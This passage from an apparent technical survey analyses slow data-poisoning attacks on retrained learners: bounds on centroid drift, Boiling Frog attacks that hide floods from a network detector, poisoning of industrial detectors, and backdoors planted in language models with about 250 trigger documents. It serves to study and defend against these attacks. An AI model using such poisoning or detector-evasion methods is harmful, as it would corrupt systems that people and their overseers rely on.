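With a memory of 1,000 points, 5,000 poisoned points move the centre by five radii, and another 5,000 move it by five more. The acceptance rule limits each step only relative to the centre's current position, and no clean data arrives to pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a program that makes room for each new point by deleting its nearest neighbour. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data it moved faster than under the simple rule, although the program had seemed likely to resist better.

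A program that never forgets is harder to move, because each new point counts for less as the data accumulates. If it starts with $n$ points, then

$$D_i\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Starting from 1,000 points, a displacement of five radii now takes at least 147,000 poisoned points instead of 5,000. The possible displacement still has no upper limit, though, and the program becomes just as slow to follow legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of letting it learn.

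### How honest data creates a ceiling

Now suppose the adversary supplies only a share $\nu$ of the new data. The rest is honest, its average stays at the original centre, and the program accepts all of it. At each step, the average change in displacement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\nu-(1-\nu)D\right].$$

The adversary's push, $\nu$, stays the same size, because each poisoned point lies one radius ahead of the centre wherever the centre happens to be. The honest pull, $(1-\nu)D$, grows with the displacement, because honest points keep arriving around the original position. Push and pull balance at $\nu/(1-\nu)$, and the full formula for the expected displacement is

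$$\mathbb{E}(D_i)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

For an adversary with 5 per cent of the data, the ceiling on the centre's displacement is $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053 radii. With a memory of 1,000 points, the expected displacement is 0.032 radii after 1,000 new points and 0.052 after 5,000, and it hardly changes after that. About 250 of those 5,000 points are poisoned. Without honest data to dilute them, the same 250 points would have moved the centre by 0.25 radii.

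The formula also gives the share of the data an adversary needs to move the centre by $D$ radii, which is $D/(1+D)$. Moving it by a tenth of a radius takes about 9 per cent of the data, and moving it by a full radius takes half. The formula predicted that one attack on a simulated web-traffic detector would need 15.2 per cent, and the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

This ceiling applies only to the average displacement, and the centre also varies randomly around that average. Kloft and Laskov prove that this variation shrinks as the memory and the number of points grow. For a memory of 1,000 and an attacker's share of 5 per cent, their formula gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. A patient adversary can wait for a favourable fluctuation, so a short memory is a weakness even when the attacker's share is small.

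There is another gap in the argument. As the sphere moves, some honest points fall outside it and the program discards them, which weakens the pull back. If the program discarded half the honest data, an adversary who sent 5 per cent of the points would supply 9.5 per cent of the accepted ones. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit $\alpha$ on false alarms, meaning the share of honest points that the program rejects. If false alarms exceed the limit, the program returns to a known safe state. Assuming that honest data is symmetric along the direction of attack, they show that

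$$\mathbb{E}(D_i)\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

Allowing the program to reject some honest points, with a false-alarm limit of 0.5 per cent, raises the ceiling for a 5 per cent adversary only from 0.053 to 0.058. The figures below are for $n=1{,}000$.

| Adversary and program | Bound or expected displacement after 5,000 points | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| All new data, program never forgets | 1.79 | none |
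| All new data, fixed memory | 5.00 | none |
| 5% of new data, fixed memory, accepts all honest points | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| 5% of new data, fixed memory, resets above 0.5% false alarms | 0.057 | 0.058 |

Unlike a rollback to the previous release, this reset removes all the accumulated displacement, but it needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest quarantining new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate. A limit set too low would almost permanently stop the program from learning. An adversary who only wanted to be a nuisance could probably do the same by deliberately triggering resets.

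### Certificates against an adversary who reacts

Most earlier work on provable defences assumed a static adversary, who poisons a dataset once before training begins. A slow poisoner who watches each release and adjusts is a dynamic adversary. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating a certificate, which states how much damage such an adversary can do to a given learner.

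The learner updates its parameters $\theta$ by a fixed rule after every data point $z$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the point comes from an adversary who knows the learner's whole history and may choose any point in an allowed set $\mathcal{A}$. Otherwise, it comes from a fixed distribution of honest data. The certificate is an upper bound on the long-run average of some loss $\ell(\theta)$, such as the error rate on a group of inputs the adversary cares about. This bound holds for every strategy the adversary could use.

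Checking the strategies one at a time is hopeless, since there are infinitely many. Bose and colleagues instead use a standard result from optimisation called weak duality. Take any function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to each state of the learner. The long-run average loss is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\;z\in\mathcal{A}}\left\{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\right\},$$

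where $\theta'$ is the state after the next update and "sup" means the largest value over all states and all allowed poisoned points. This works because the changes in $\lambda$ cancel out over a long run, so adding them does not alter the average loss. The adversary's whole future then reduces to the worst single step. Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a loose one.

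A one-dimensional example shows how it works. Let the learner estimate an average by $\theta'=(1-\eta)\theta+\eta z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The true average is zero, poisoned points must lie within a distance $R$ of it, and the loss is simply how far the estimate has moved in the adversary's chosen direction. With $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\eta$, the expression in braces becomes

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\theta+\eta\varepsilon z}{\eta}+\theta-\frac{\theta}{\eta}=\varepsilon z\le\varepsilon R.$$

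The limit does not depend on the state $\theta$, so the adversary gains nothing by watching the learner in this case. With 5 per cent poison and $R=1$, the limit is 0.05.

Kloft and Laskov's ceiling was slightly higher, at 0.053, because their sphere moves with the centre and lets the adversary place points further out as the attack proceeds. The gap widens quickly as the adversary's share of the data grows. At 50 per cent, the fixed filter limits the displacement to 0.5 and the moving filter limits it to 1. At 100 per cent, the fixed filter limits it to 1, while the moving filter sets no limit. A fixed reference therefore helps in filtering data as well as in testing models, although a fixed filter cannot adapt to legitimate change.

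For realistic learners, Bose and colleagues restrict $\lambda$ to quadratic functions, so that convex optimisation can find a good one efficiently. They do this for estimating averages in many dimensions and for linear classifiers, which make a yes-or-no decision from a weighted sum of the inputs. They then choose the learner's settings by minimising its ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate, averaged over example datasets because a developer rarely knows the honest distribution in advance.

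In tests on image classification with 1 to 5 per cent poison, three kinds of attack all did less damage than the certificates allowed. A valid upper limit must pass that test, but the test can't show how much more damage a better attack could do. The certificate also covers only an average over time. A shop's assistant could approve every refund for one week in fifty, causing heavy losses that week, and still have a respectable long-run average.

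*Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a post from ServiceNow, where one of the researchers worked, presents the method as relevant to models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It also suggests that the method can protect reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. But the paper's reward model is only a linear function of features from BERT, an older language model that stays fixed throughout, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

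### When honest data moves too

All these limits assume that the distribution of honest data does not change over time. But the appliance shop's customers ask about heaters in winter and fans in summer, and they will ask about products that do not exist yet.

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study a model that trains on a sequence of batches, with a penalty for moving far from its previous weights. This setup is closer to gated updating than learning from one point at a time is. They ask whether the error shrinks to zero as the batches accumulate.

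If the adversary poisons only a fixed number of batches, $K$, however many there are in total, the developer can recover even if the poison in them is enormous. Hu and Duan's defence compares each update with the one before, after removing the influence of the model's earlier history, and discards both if the comparison looks anomalous. For linear regression with suitably informative data, the error due to the attack is then proportional to $K^2/T$, where $T$ is the total number of batches, so doubling $K$ requires four times as many batches to keep the error the same.

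Hu and Duan prove that if the adversary poisons a constant fraction of the batches and always shifts the data in a chosen direction, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees convergence, even when each shift is small. A persistent shift looks the same as a real change in the world, so a penalty strong enough to block one will also block the other. If the adversary adds only small random noise with no consistent direction, the model can still converge, though more slowly.

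Slow poisoning is frequent, small and consistent in direction, so it falls in the case without a guarantee. Kloft and Laskov's 5 per cent adversary also leaves a permanent error, but it is small enough that a developer may be able to tolerate it. The more serious problem is that their ceiling is on the distance from the honest average. If that average is itself moving, the developer can't tell how much of the movement the adversary caused.

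Hu and Duan also ran image-classification tests in which the adversary poisoned 10 of 100 batches. With a pretrained model, accuracy stayed fairly stable under attack, while the score comparing consecutive updates rose sharply at each poisoned batch. Measuring how the model changes can therefore reveal an attack that a performance test misses, at least when the attacks are large and occasional, but a slow poisoner would try to avoid causing such sharp rises.

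### Where language models break the assumptions

In the centroid detector, every point moves the same centroid, so honest points counteract the poisoned ones. Honest data may not correct a language model in the same way, because training adjusts billions of weights and an example about dishwashers may have almost no effect on how the model responds to a rare phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, provide the strongest evidence that diluting poisoned data with clean data can fail to protect a model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor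 at every size, while 100 were not. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. For that share, Kloft and Laskov's formula would give a displacement of less than two millionths of a radius.

This is probably because clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not affect how the model responds to it. Hillel and colleagues' earlier result fits this explanation, since ordinary feedback data does not mention an invented animal or a piece of false financial news. A behaviour that honest users exercise every week, such as deciding refund claims, should be more like the centroid, because honest votes counteract the poisoner's. A limit based on the poisoner's share of the data may be a rough guide there, but nobody has derived one for a language model.

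Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. These experiments were single training runs on models of modest size, with no evaluation gate at the end. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors, so a fixed number of poisoned examples may not be enough if they arrive over many months.

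The bounds also require a measure of distance that tracks harm. In the detector, displacement determines by definition whether the attack gets through. The distance between two versions of a language model's weights does not determine how harmful the change is, because a small change might add a backdoor and a large one might only teach the model Portuguese. Some researchers try to certify regions of weights in which a chosen behaviour holds, but someone must first choose the behaviour.

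The formulas also assume a known poison rate, but a developer seldom knows it. The relevant figure is the adversary's share of the training data, which can be far larger than their share of use. Suppose an adversary accounts for one in a thousand of the shop's conversations and votes on all of them, while other customers vote on one conversation in a hundred. If the shop trains only on conversations with votes, the adversary supplies about 9 per cent of the training data.

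### Which limits matter most

Shortening each step only delays an adversary who controls all the data. Halving the radius of the sphere or doubling the memory doubles the number of poisoned points needed to cover a given distance. When honest data limits the adversary's share, a smaller radius also reduces the maximum distance proportionally, while the length of the memory still affects only the speed and the random wandering.

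The adversary's share of the data has a steeper effect. An adversary with 20 per cent can move the centre by a quarter of a radius, one with 50 per cent by a full radius, and one with 80 per cent by four radii. A cap of 0.1 per cent per account does little good if the adversary can open 500 accounts, so how well a cap works depends on how well the developer can tell who controls each account.

Research on training a shared model across many machines leads to the same conclusion. Each machine proposes changes to the model, and an adversary may control some of the machines. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any rule that combines proposals without using earlier ones can be left with a permanent error, because small harmful changes hidden in the normal variation accumulate. A rule that also uses earlier proposals can do better. According to *Byzantine-Resilient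 Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), the total deviation of a machine following such an attack grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, while an honest machine's random deviations partly cancel, so their total grows like $\sqrt{T}$. If the attacker's consistent deviation per round is a fifth of the normal variation, the two totals are equal after 25 rounds, but after 400 the attacker's total is four times as large.

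This defence works only if participants keep the same identity. An adversary who opens new accounts every week starts each week with a clean record. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* suggests registering participants in advance, which a shop could do by accepting votes only from customers with a purchase history. Registration would be much harder to enforce on a public chatbot with free accounts.

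For language models, the developer should also limit the number of examples that any one source can contribute on a narrow topic or unusual phrase, since even a small share of the training data can contain enough poisoned examples for an attack. The total matters as well as the weekly number, because five poisoned documents a week add up to 250 in under a year. A developer who keeps all past data and retrains from scratch then trains the model on all 250 in a single run. Keeping old data slows the attack on the centroid by diluting the poison, but it may help an adversary install a backdoor.

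## Experiments on retrained detectors and image classifiers

Researchers tested slow poisoning in experiments before Kloft and Laskov published their bounds. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with network traffic. They called the gradual version of their attack "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale that a frog will let itself be boiled if the water heats slowly enough.

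### How a network detector learned to ignore a flood

The detector measures the volume of traffic on every link of a large network. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, for example with the working day, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. A method called principal component analysis (PCA) finds those patterns. Four were enough for Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes that supplied the data. The detector splits each new set of measurements $y$ into two parts,

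$$y = y_n + y_a,$$

where $y_n$ is the part that the four patterns can reproduce and $y_a$ is the remainder. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

Before flooding a route through the network, the adversary sends extra, fluctuating traffic along it. PCA models normal traffic using the directions of greatest variation, so fluctuation on that route begins to count as normal. Geometrically, the space of normal traffic turns towards the direction of the planned flood. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, a flood of size $\delta$ leaves a remainder of $\delta\sin\varphi$. Reducing the angle from 90 to 30 degrees halves the remainder and cuts its square to a quarter, which may be enough to bring it below the detection threshold.

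Traffic changes over time, so the operator retrains the detector from scratch every week, after removing anything the current detector flagged. The detector still drifts, because the old detector filters the new one's training data. A slightly more tolerant detector lets slightly more of the adversary's traffic into that data, which makes its successor more tolerant again. Retraining from scratch therefore doesn't protect a developer whose data filter also learns from the incoming data.

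Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported all but one of the figures below in an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. The exception, 38 per cent, comes from *ANTIDOTE*.

| Attack | Traffic added to the poisoned route | Floods missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 4% |
| One week, adversary sees the traffic on one link | 4% on average | about 8% |
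| One week, adversary sees the traffic on one link | 10% on average | 24% |
| One week, adversary sees the whole network and its future traffic | 10% on average | 38% |
| Three weeks, gradual | rises by 5% from week to week | about 50% |

To find the limits of the method, Rubinstein and colleagues included an unrealistic adversary who knows the network's future traffic. Even that adversary needed about 30 per cent extra traffic to hide 90 per cent of floods after a single week, an increase the operator would probably notice. Spreading the poison over several weeks avoids this problem. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared schedules in which the poison grew by 1, 2, 5 or 15 per cent a week. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were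 harder to notice.

These rates are averages over simulated floods on all 144 routes at every five-minute interval of a week. Nelson found that the original detector consistently left small remainders on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, which made a flood easier to hide there. A real adversary would look for such a route, so the average understates what they could achieve on it.

Rubinstein and colleagues used synthetic traffic for the multi-week tests in *ANTIDOTE* because the six months of real Abilene data varied so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. The synthetic weeks all followed the same underlying pattern, which should have made detection easier, but the detector still failed. The test can't show whether an operator could tell poison from genuine growth in traffic, the harder problem that Hu and Duan later analysed.

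### ANTIDOTE

Giving the detector more patterns to work with did not help. Rubinstein and colleagues instead changed how it measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can dominate. Their detector, also called ANTIDOTE, uses the median absolute deviation,

$$\operatorname{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\left|r_i-\operatorname{median}_j r_j\right|.$$

It is the median distance of the readings from their own median. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, it is 1. If an adversary replaces the 14 with 1,000, it is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 442. ANTIDOTE looks for directions in which this more stable measure is large, so a minority of wildly fluctuating readings has much less influence on what it treats as normal. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with statistics based on medians.

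ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector on clean data and much better on poisoned data. It also rejected more of the poisoned training traffic. In Nelson's results for a one-week attack that added 10 per cent to the traffic, the poison only slightly worsened ANTIDOTE's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, but greatly worsened the original detector's. With more poison, the original detector came close to guessing at random.

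The defence relies on most of the data being genuine, because an adversary who controls more than half of the readings can move the median as far as they like. An adversary who controls fewer can still move it a little. If a tenth of the readings are poison and all of them are enormous, the median moves to about the 56th percentile of the genuine readings. This error is limited but permanent, like the one Kloft and Laskov found for their centroid. A developer could probably tolerate it in a traffic detector. It is less clear what would replace the median for a language model's training data, where the poison may be a few hundred ordinary-looking documents.

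### Industrial detectors that were hard to poison

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about detectors for industrial plants. These detectors learn how a plant's sensor readings normally behave and raise an alert when the readings deviate from that behavior. The adversary controls one or more sensors and wants to report, say, a low water level in a full tank, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The operator regularly retrains the detector on recent readings that caused no alert.

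The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then tries to reconstruct the original. It reconstructs familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an attack. Kravchik and Shabtai gave the adversary full knowledge of the network, including its weights and retraining schedule. To succeed, the adversary had to hide the final attack without the poisoned readings triggering an alert beforehand. The retrained detector also had to raise no false alarms on clean validation data, which is in effect a regression test.

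The first experiments used artificial signals, such as a wave that swings between −1 and 1, and an alert threshold of 0.2. In the easiest set-up, poisoning could hide distortions of up to 0.4. Hiding a distortion that large took more poisoned samples than there were original training samples, and the number needed grew with the original training set. Every attempt to hide a larger distortion triggered an alert, either on the poison itself or on the clean validation data. When the detector read the signal in short overlapping windows, as industrial detectors usually do, neither attack method could hide any significant distortion at the top of the wave. Attacks there push a reading above its normal maximum and are usually the most valuable to an adversary.

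The more realistic test used recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten recorded attacks that falsified sensor readings. They could not hide any of them at full size, but they could hide smaller versions of four. In one of those four, the reported water level slowly falls until the tank overflows. They could hide this attack only after shrinking it from 0.89 to 0.55 on the study's scale.

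Changes to the detector stopped all four of these successful attacks. One of them involved no poisoning, because the smaller attack was already below the alert threshold, and halving the threshold exposed it. Adding two related sensors to the detector prevented the poisoning in the other three. The failure of two search methods doesn't prove that no attack exists, but the test conditions were quite favorable to the adversary, who had full knowledge of the detector and a fairly small training set to overcome.

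Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons for the detector's resistance. The first is that physical laws tie the readings together. The water in a tank can rise only if more flows in than out, so a false level reading conflicts with the flow meter. The second is that the network has few parameters, enough to learn these relationships but not enough to fit one attack without changing its predictions on clean data. That would explain why the clean validation test was so useful.

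### What the later plant studies changed

The 2020 version claimed robustness in its title, but the next version, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), presented the same two attack methods as effective on both artificial and real data. The findings conflict less than the titles do, because poisoning had already hidden some small attacks in the first version, which based its claim of robustness on the larger ones.

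In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) then extended the tests to two more real datasets and to detectors with different designs. They kept the earlier conditions that neither the poison nor clean data may trigger an alert. Their detector raises an alert only if the error stays above the threshold for every reading in a time window. This avoids false alarms from brief spikes, but one reading in each window with an error that doesn't exceed the threshold is enough to prevent an alert.

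The most important addition was a simulated chemical plant that reacts to the poison. Earlier experiments had used recordings, in which a false temperature at noon has no effect on the pressure at one o'clock. In a working plant, the controller responds to the false temperature, which changes other readings and may expose the adversary or weaken the attack. Kravchik and colleagues concluded that plants under active control are difficult to poison, although they consider both attack methods effective in general.

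An assistant that learns from its users also reacts to an attack, which could help or hinder the adversary. Once the appliance shop's assistant becomes more lenient about refunds, honest customers will see and vote on more lenient decisions. If they upvote those decisions because they like getting refunds, they will help the adversary. But the extra refunds could also lead a manager to check the accounts and discover the attack. A recorded dataset of votes would miss both effects.

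### Why one detector drifted and the other mostly held

The network and plant experiments differ in what happens when the detector notices some of the poison. In Rubinstein and colleagues' network experiments, the operator only deletes the flagged traffic, so the adversary loses part of that week's poison but can continue the attack. In the plant experiments, a single alert counts as failure for the adversary. A developer who silently discards suspicious feedback is like the network operator and lets the adversary keep trying without consequence. Investigating where the feedback came from would make each failed attempt riskier for the adversary.

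The structure of the data probably matters too. Traffic on one route can fluctuate while most of the network stays the same, so little in the clean data conflicts with a new pattern there. In the plant, a false reading conflicts with readings from other sensors. This fits the finding that adding two sensors helped, since each one added readings that the false one could conflict with.

The attacks on the water plant were also more ambitious. Most of the recorded ones set a sensor far outside the range it had ever reported during normal operation, so the poisoner had to make the detector accept something unlike any clean reading without changing how it treated the clean readings. The floods on Abilene were also large, but PCA treats large variation as important, so the adversary's own traffic helped to redefine what was normal. The studies also measured success differently. A missed-flood rate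 of 50 per cent is an average over many routes and times, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai tested whether one particular attack could go undetected.

A language model's behaviours seem closer to the network case. As with the favoured repair firm, one behaviour can change without conflicting with the shop's other tests, and billions of parameters leave much more room for exceptions than the plant's small network had. But some behaviours may be more tightly linked. A model trained to approve fraudulent refunds might also become careless about other rules, and a regression test on those rules could expose the poison. The detector experiments are a reason to look for such links, but they don't show how common the links are.

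### A stable score before a sudden failure

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, tested an adversary who wanted to ruin a whole model before anyone could react, rather than hide one event as in the network and plant studies. They trained an image classifier for 20,000 update steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For the next 1,000 steps, the adversary made small changes to the training images, and the model's accuracy stayed near 82 per cent. One more update, on a batch of unaltered images, then cut accuracy from 82.09 to 27.66 per cent.

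Without any preparation, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38 to 72.07 per cent, so the preparation made the final drop nearly five times as large. The preparation changed how the model would respond to a particular training batch without noticeably changing how well it classified photographs. The test score could not detect this change because it measured only the model's current behaviour.

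The adversary had far more control than a customer who votes on a chatbot's answers. They could see the model's weights at every step and adjust the poison to suit them. They could change every image in every batch during the preparatory phase, and they knew in advance which batch would cause the collapse. The altered images made up 4.76 per cent of all the images the model had processed, a figure that understates the attack because the adversary controlled all of the recent training data.

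Pang and colleagues focused on models that update continuously while in use, where the collapse happens before a monitor can intervene. With a release gate, the developer would find that the candidate's accuracy had fallen to 28 per cent and keep the old version in service. But, as with other slow poisoning, the old version would already carry the damage, and the next candidate trained from it on similar data might fail too. Searching the final batch for bad data would find nothing, because those images were clean. The developer would have to go back to a version from before the preparatory phase, which is difficult without knowing when that phase began.

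This result also limits what a developer can infer from steady test scores. Fifty releases with the same accuracy might be equally sound, or they might include a growing weakness that no test measures. Pang and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility under extreme conditions, but they did not show that an adversary could achieve it through ordinary user feedback.

### Looking for poison by comparing model versions

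Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, found a way to detect this kind of preparation by keeping an old copy of the model. An altered image looks almost the same as a clean one to a person, and the current model's output on it isn't very revealing either. Zhu and colleagues instead show the same image to the current model and to an earlier version, and measure how much their answers differ. They call this the memorization discrepancy,

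$$\mathbb{D}\left(f(x;\theta^{t-k}),\,f(x;\theta^{t})\right),$$

where $f(x;\theta^t)$ is the current model's set of probabilities for image $x$, $\theta^{t-k}$ are the weights from $k$ rounds earlier, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. They mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical.

Suppose there are only two categories, and the old model gives a picture a 90 per cent chance of being a cat. If the current model gives it 88 per cent, the discrepancy is about 0.002. At 60 per cent, it is about 0.23, more than a hundred times as large.

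The discrepancy between the current model and an earlier one grew for both clean and poisoned images as Zhu and colleagues compared it with older models. It grew faster for poisoned images because the adversary designs each one to affect the current weights, and the same alteration affects an older model differently. Comparing models only one round apart gives a much weaker signal. The method also helped to distinguish poison from unfamiliar but honest data. For photographs of house numbers, which belong to no CIFAR-10 category, the discrepancy depended less on how far back the comparison went than it did for poison.

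Zhu and colleagues also use an old reference model to help identify suspicious training images before they affect the next update. They then correct only these images, because correcting clean ones reduces accuracy.

The method depends on the adversary tailoring the poison to the current weights. Smaller alterations left a smaller difference between clean and poisoned images. A customer who only votes on answers can't see the weights, so their poison may not show this difference. An adversary who knew about the defence might also try to design poison that looks normal to both versions, though they would need access to the old one. If the old version already contains much of the drift, it will differ less from the current model. Running old and new versions of a language model on the same feedback data would probably be easy, but the CIFAR-10 results don't show how many honest examples such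 a comparison would flag.

### Drift detection in 2026

A more recent study, Hong's *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), examined the limits of drift detectors but did not involve poisoned training data. Hong gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next readings, and several detectors monitored the prediction error. The detectors almost never raised an alarm when the drift was slower than a certain speed, and almost always did when it was faster. This threshold depended on the detector and the robot, but the size of the prediction model made little difference.

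Drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle went undetected at every strength Hong tried. Some drift made a one-legged robot called Hopper fall before any detector reacted. At one strength, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data. This is an extreme case, because Hopper fell about half the time even with almost no drift. Still, a developer who relies on monitoring after release should ask how much harm could occur before the monitor has enough data to raise an alarm.

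Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on a malware classifier can work differently on the separate tool that detects drift.

### Why accuracy is a weak proxy for harm

The collapse on CIFAR-10 is large enough that developers would notice it. Nelson's dissertation similarly describes how an adversary who controlled 1 per cent of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter unusable by causing it to reject legitimate mail. Users soon complain about such a filter or switch it off. Someone who wants fraudulent refunds from the shop's assistant, however, needs it to work well enough that the shop keeps using it.

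Harm and accuracy can also change independently. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one conversation in 100,000 changes the assistant's overall accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. An update that makes the assistant worse at arithmetic may lower its accuracy without making it more likely to approve false claims. Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer for each test item. Every CIFAR-10 photograph comes with a label, but people may disagree about whether an assistant has flattered a customer too much.

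The detector studies are closer to the problem of harmful assistants, because the adversary wants a particular bad event to pass while everything else looks normal, and because a missed flood is a direct measure of harm. But the models were small, and the plant detector's small size may have helped protect it. In other respects the experiments were harder on the defender than real feedback would be. Kravchik and Shabtai gave the adversary the detector's weights, as Pang and colleagues did with their classifier, whereas a chatbot's users normally can't access its weights. These differences affect the results in opposite directions, so neither the 50 per cent rate of missed floods nor the failure of the attacks on the water plant can be assumed to apply to an assistant.

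None of these experiments required each retrained model to pass a full release gate before use. The operator of the network detector filtered the training data but did not test the new detector before using it. A weekly test with simulated floods could have revealed the problem, but only if the operator had checked each route separately. If poisoning raised the miss rate on one route from 4 to 50 per cent and left the other 143 unchanged, the average would rise only from 4 to about 4.3 per cent. A network operator can list and test every route, but an assistant's developer has no such list of behaviours and has to guess which ones an adversary would choose.

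## Experiments on whether gates keep poison out of language models

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested a gate on language models that keep learning from what people tell them. At the poison rates described below, each run consisted of roughly 70 to 100 small updates, any of which the gate could reject. This is one of the closest experiments so far to slow poisoning of a gated language model, but the poison was false facts, not harmful behaviour, and in nearly all tests the adversary chose the lies in advance and never adapted.

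### A model that learns from a stream of claims

Metales and Grabenheinrich used three small models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. This makes an update easy to undo, because the program can save a copy of the adapter before training and restore it afterwards.

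The claims arrived in chunks of 16. The stream contained 400 true claims about invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions, which no model could have known beforehand. It also contained lies. Half gave wrong answers about the same invented people, though never about a fact that the stream also stated correctly. The other half contradicted real facts that the model already knew, for example by placing a famous building in the wrong city. There were 171 lies at a poison rate of 30 per cent and 400 at 50 per cent. Every claim appeared twice.

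For each chunk, the gate first filtered the data by deciding which claims to accept. The system then trained a candidate adapter on those claims, mixed with some it had accepted earlier. Finally, the gate tested the retrained model, and the system either committed the candidate or rolled back to the saved copy.

At the end of a run, the researchers counted a lie about an invented person as absorbed if the model ranked the false answer above the 11 to 17 alternatives. They counted a lie about a real fact as absorbed if the model ranked the false answer above the true one. They also tested the model on 400 known facts that none of the checks had used, to see how much old knowledge it had kept.

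### Surprise and an outside judge

The first check selects claims that surprise the model, so that the system doesn't waste training on things the model already knows. For a claim $c$ with a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, surprise is

$$s_\theta(c)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. The system selected a claim if its surprise was above 1, which means that the model gave the answer's tokens a geometric average probability below about 37 per cent.

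Surprise measures novelty, and a lie about a known fact is always novel because it contradicts what the model has learned. Systems with no check other than surprise absorbed 99–100 per cent of the lies about known facts and 84–93 per cent of all lies. A surprise-driven system and one that selected the same number of claims from each chunk at random trained on lies at about the same rate, but the surprise-driven system absorbed 99.5 per cent of the lies about known facts, compared with 88.9 per cent for random selection. A developer who favours unusual feedback because it seems informative should therefore expect no protection against poisoning, and possibly some harm.

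The second check is an outside judge that labels each claim true or false. With a perfect judge and 30 per cent poison, the smallest model learned 86 per cent of the new facts and kept 98 per cent of the old ones. Metales and Grabenheinrich then simulated judges that were 60 to 90 per cent accurate and always made the same mistake about the same claim. The model learned nearly every false claim the judge approved and very few of those it rejected, so an adversary would look for false claims that the judge gets wrong.

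### Why the regression test did not filter the lies

The regression test ran after training. It used 200 known facts to measure how strongly the model preferred the true answer to a false one, compared with the original model. The system rolled back the update if the average preference had weakened by much more than it did in runs with no poison. Bio-creep cannot explain the results because the reference was always the original model.

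Metales and Grabenheinrich had built the test as their main safety check. The table gives their results at 30 per cent poison, along with the share of poison one would expect from the judge's mistakes alone. With a share of lies $p$ in the stream and a judge of accuracy $a$, that expected share is

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}.$$

| Judge accuracy | Rollbacks per run | Poison among learned claims, with test | Without test | Expected from the judge alone | New facts learned, with test | Without test |
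|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 26.3 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 46% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 38.3 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 15.5% | 40% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 15.3 | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% | 63% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.5% | 79% | 80% |

At a judge accuracy of 0.7, the test rolled back more than half of the updates, yet poison still made up 14.7 per cent of the learned claims, compared with 15.3 per cent without the test. The expected share of poison is close to the measured share in every row, so the judge's errors seem to account for almost all of the poison, with or without the test.

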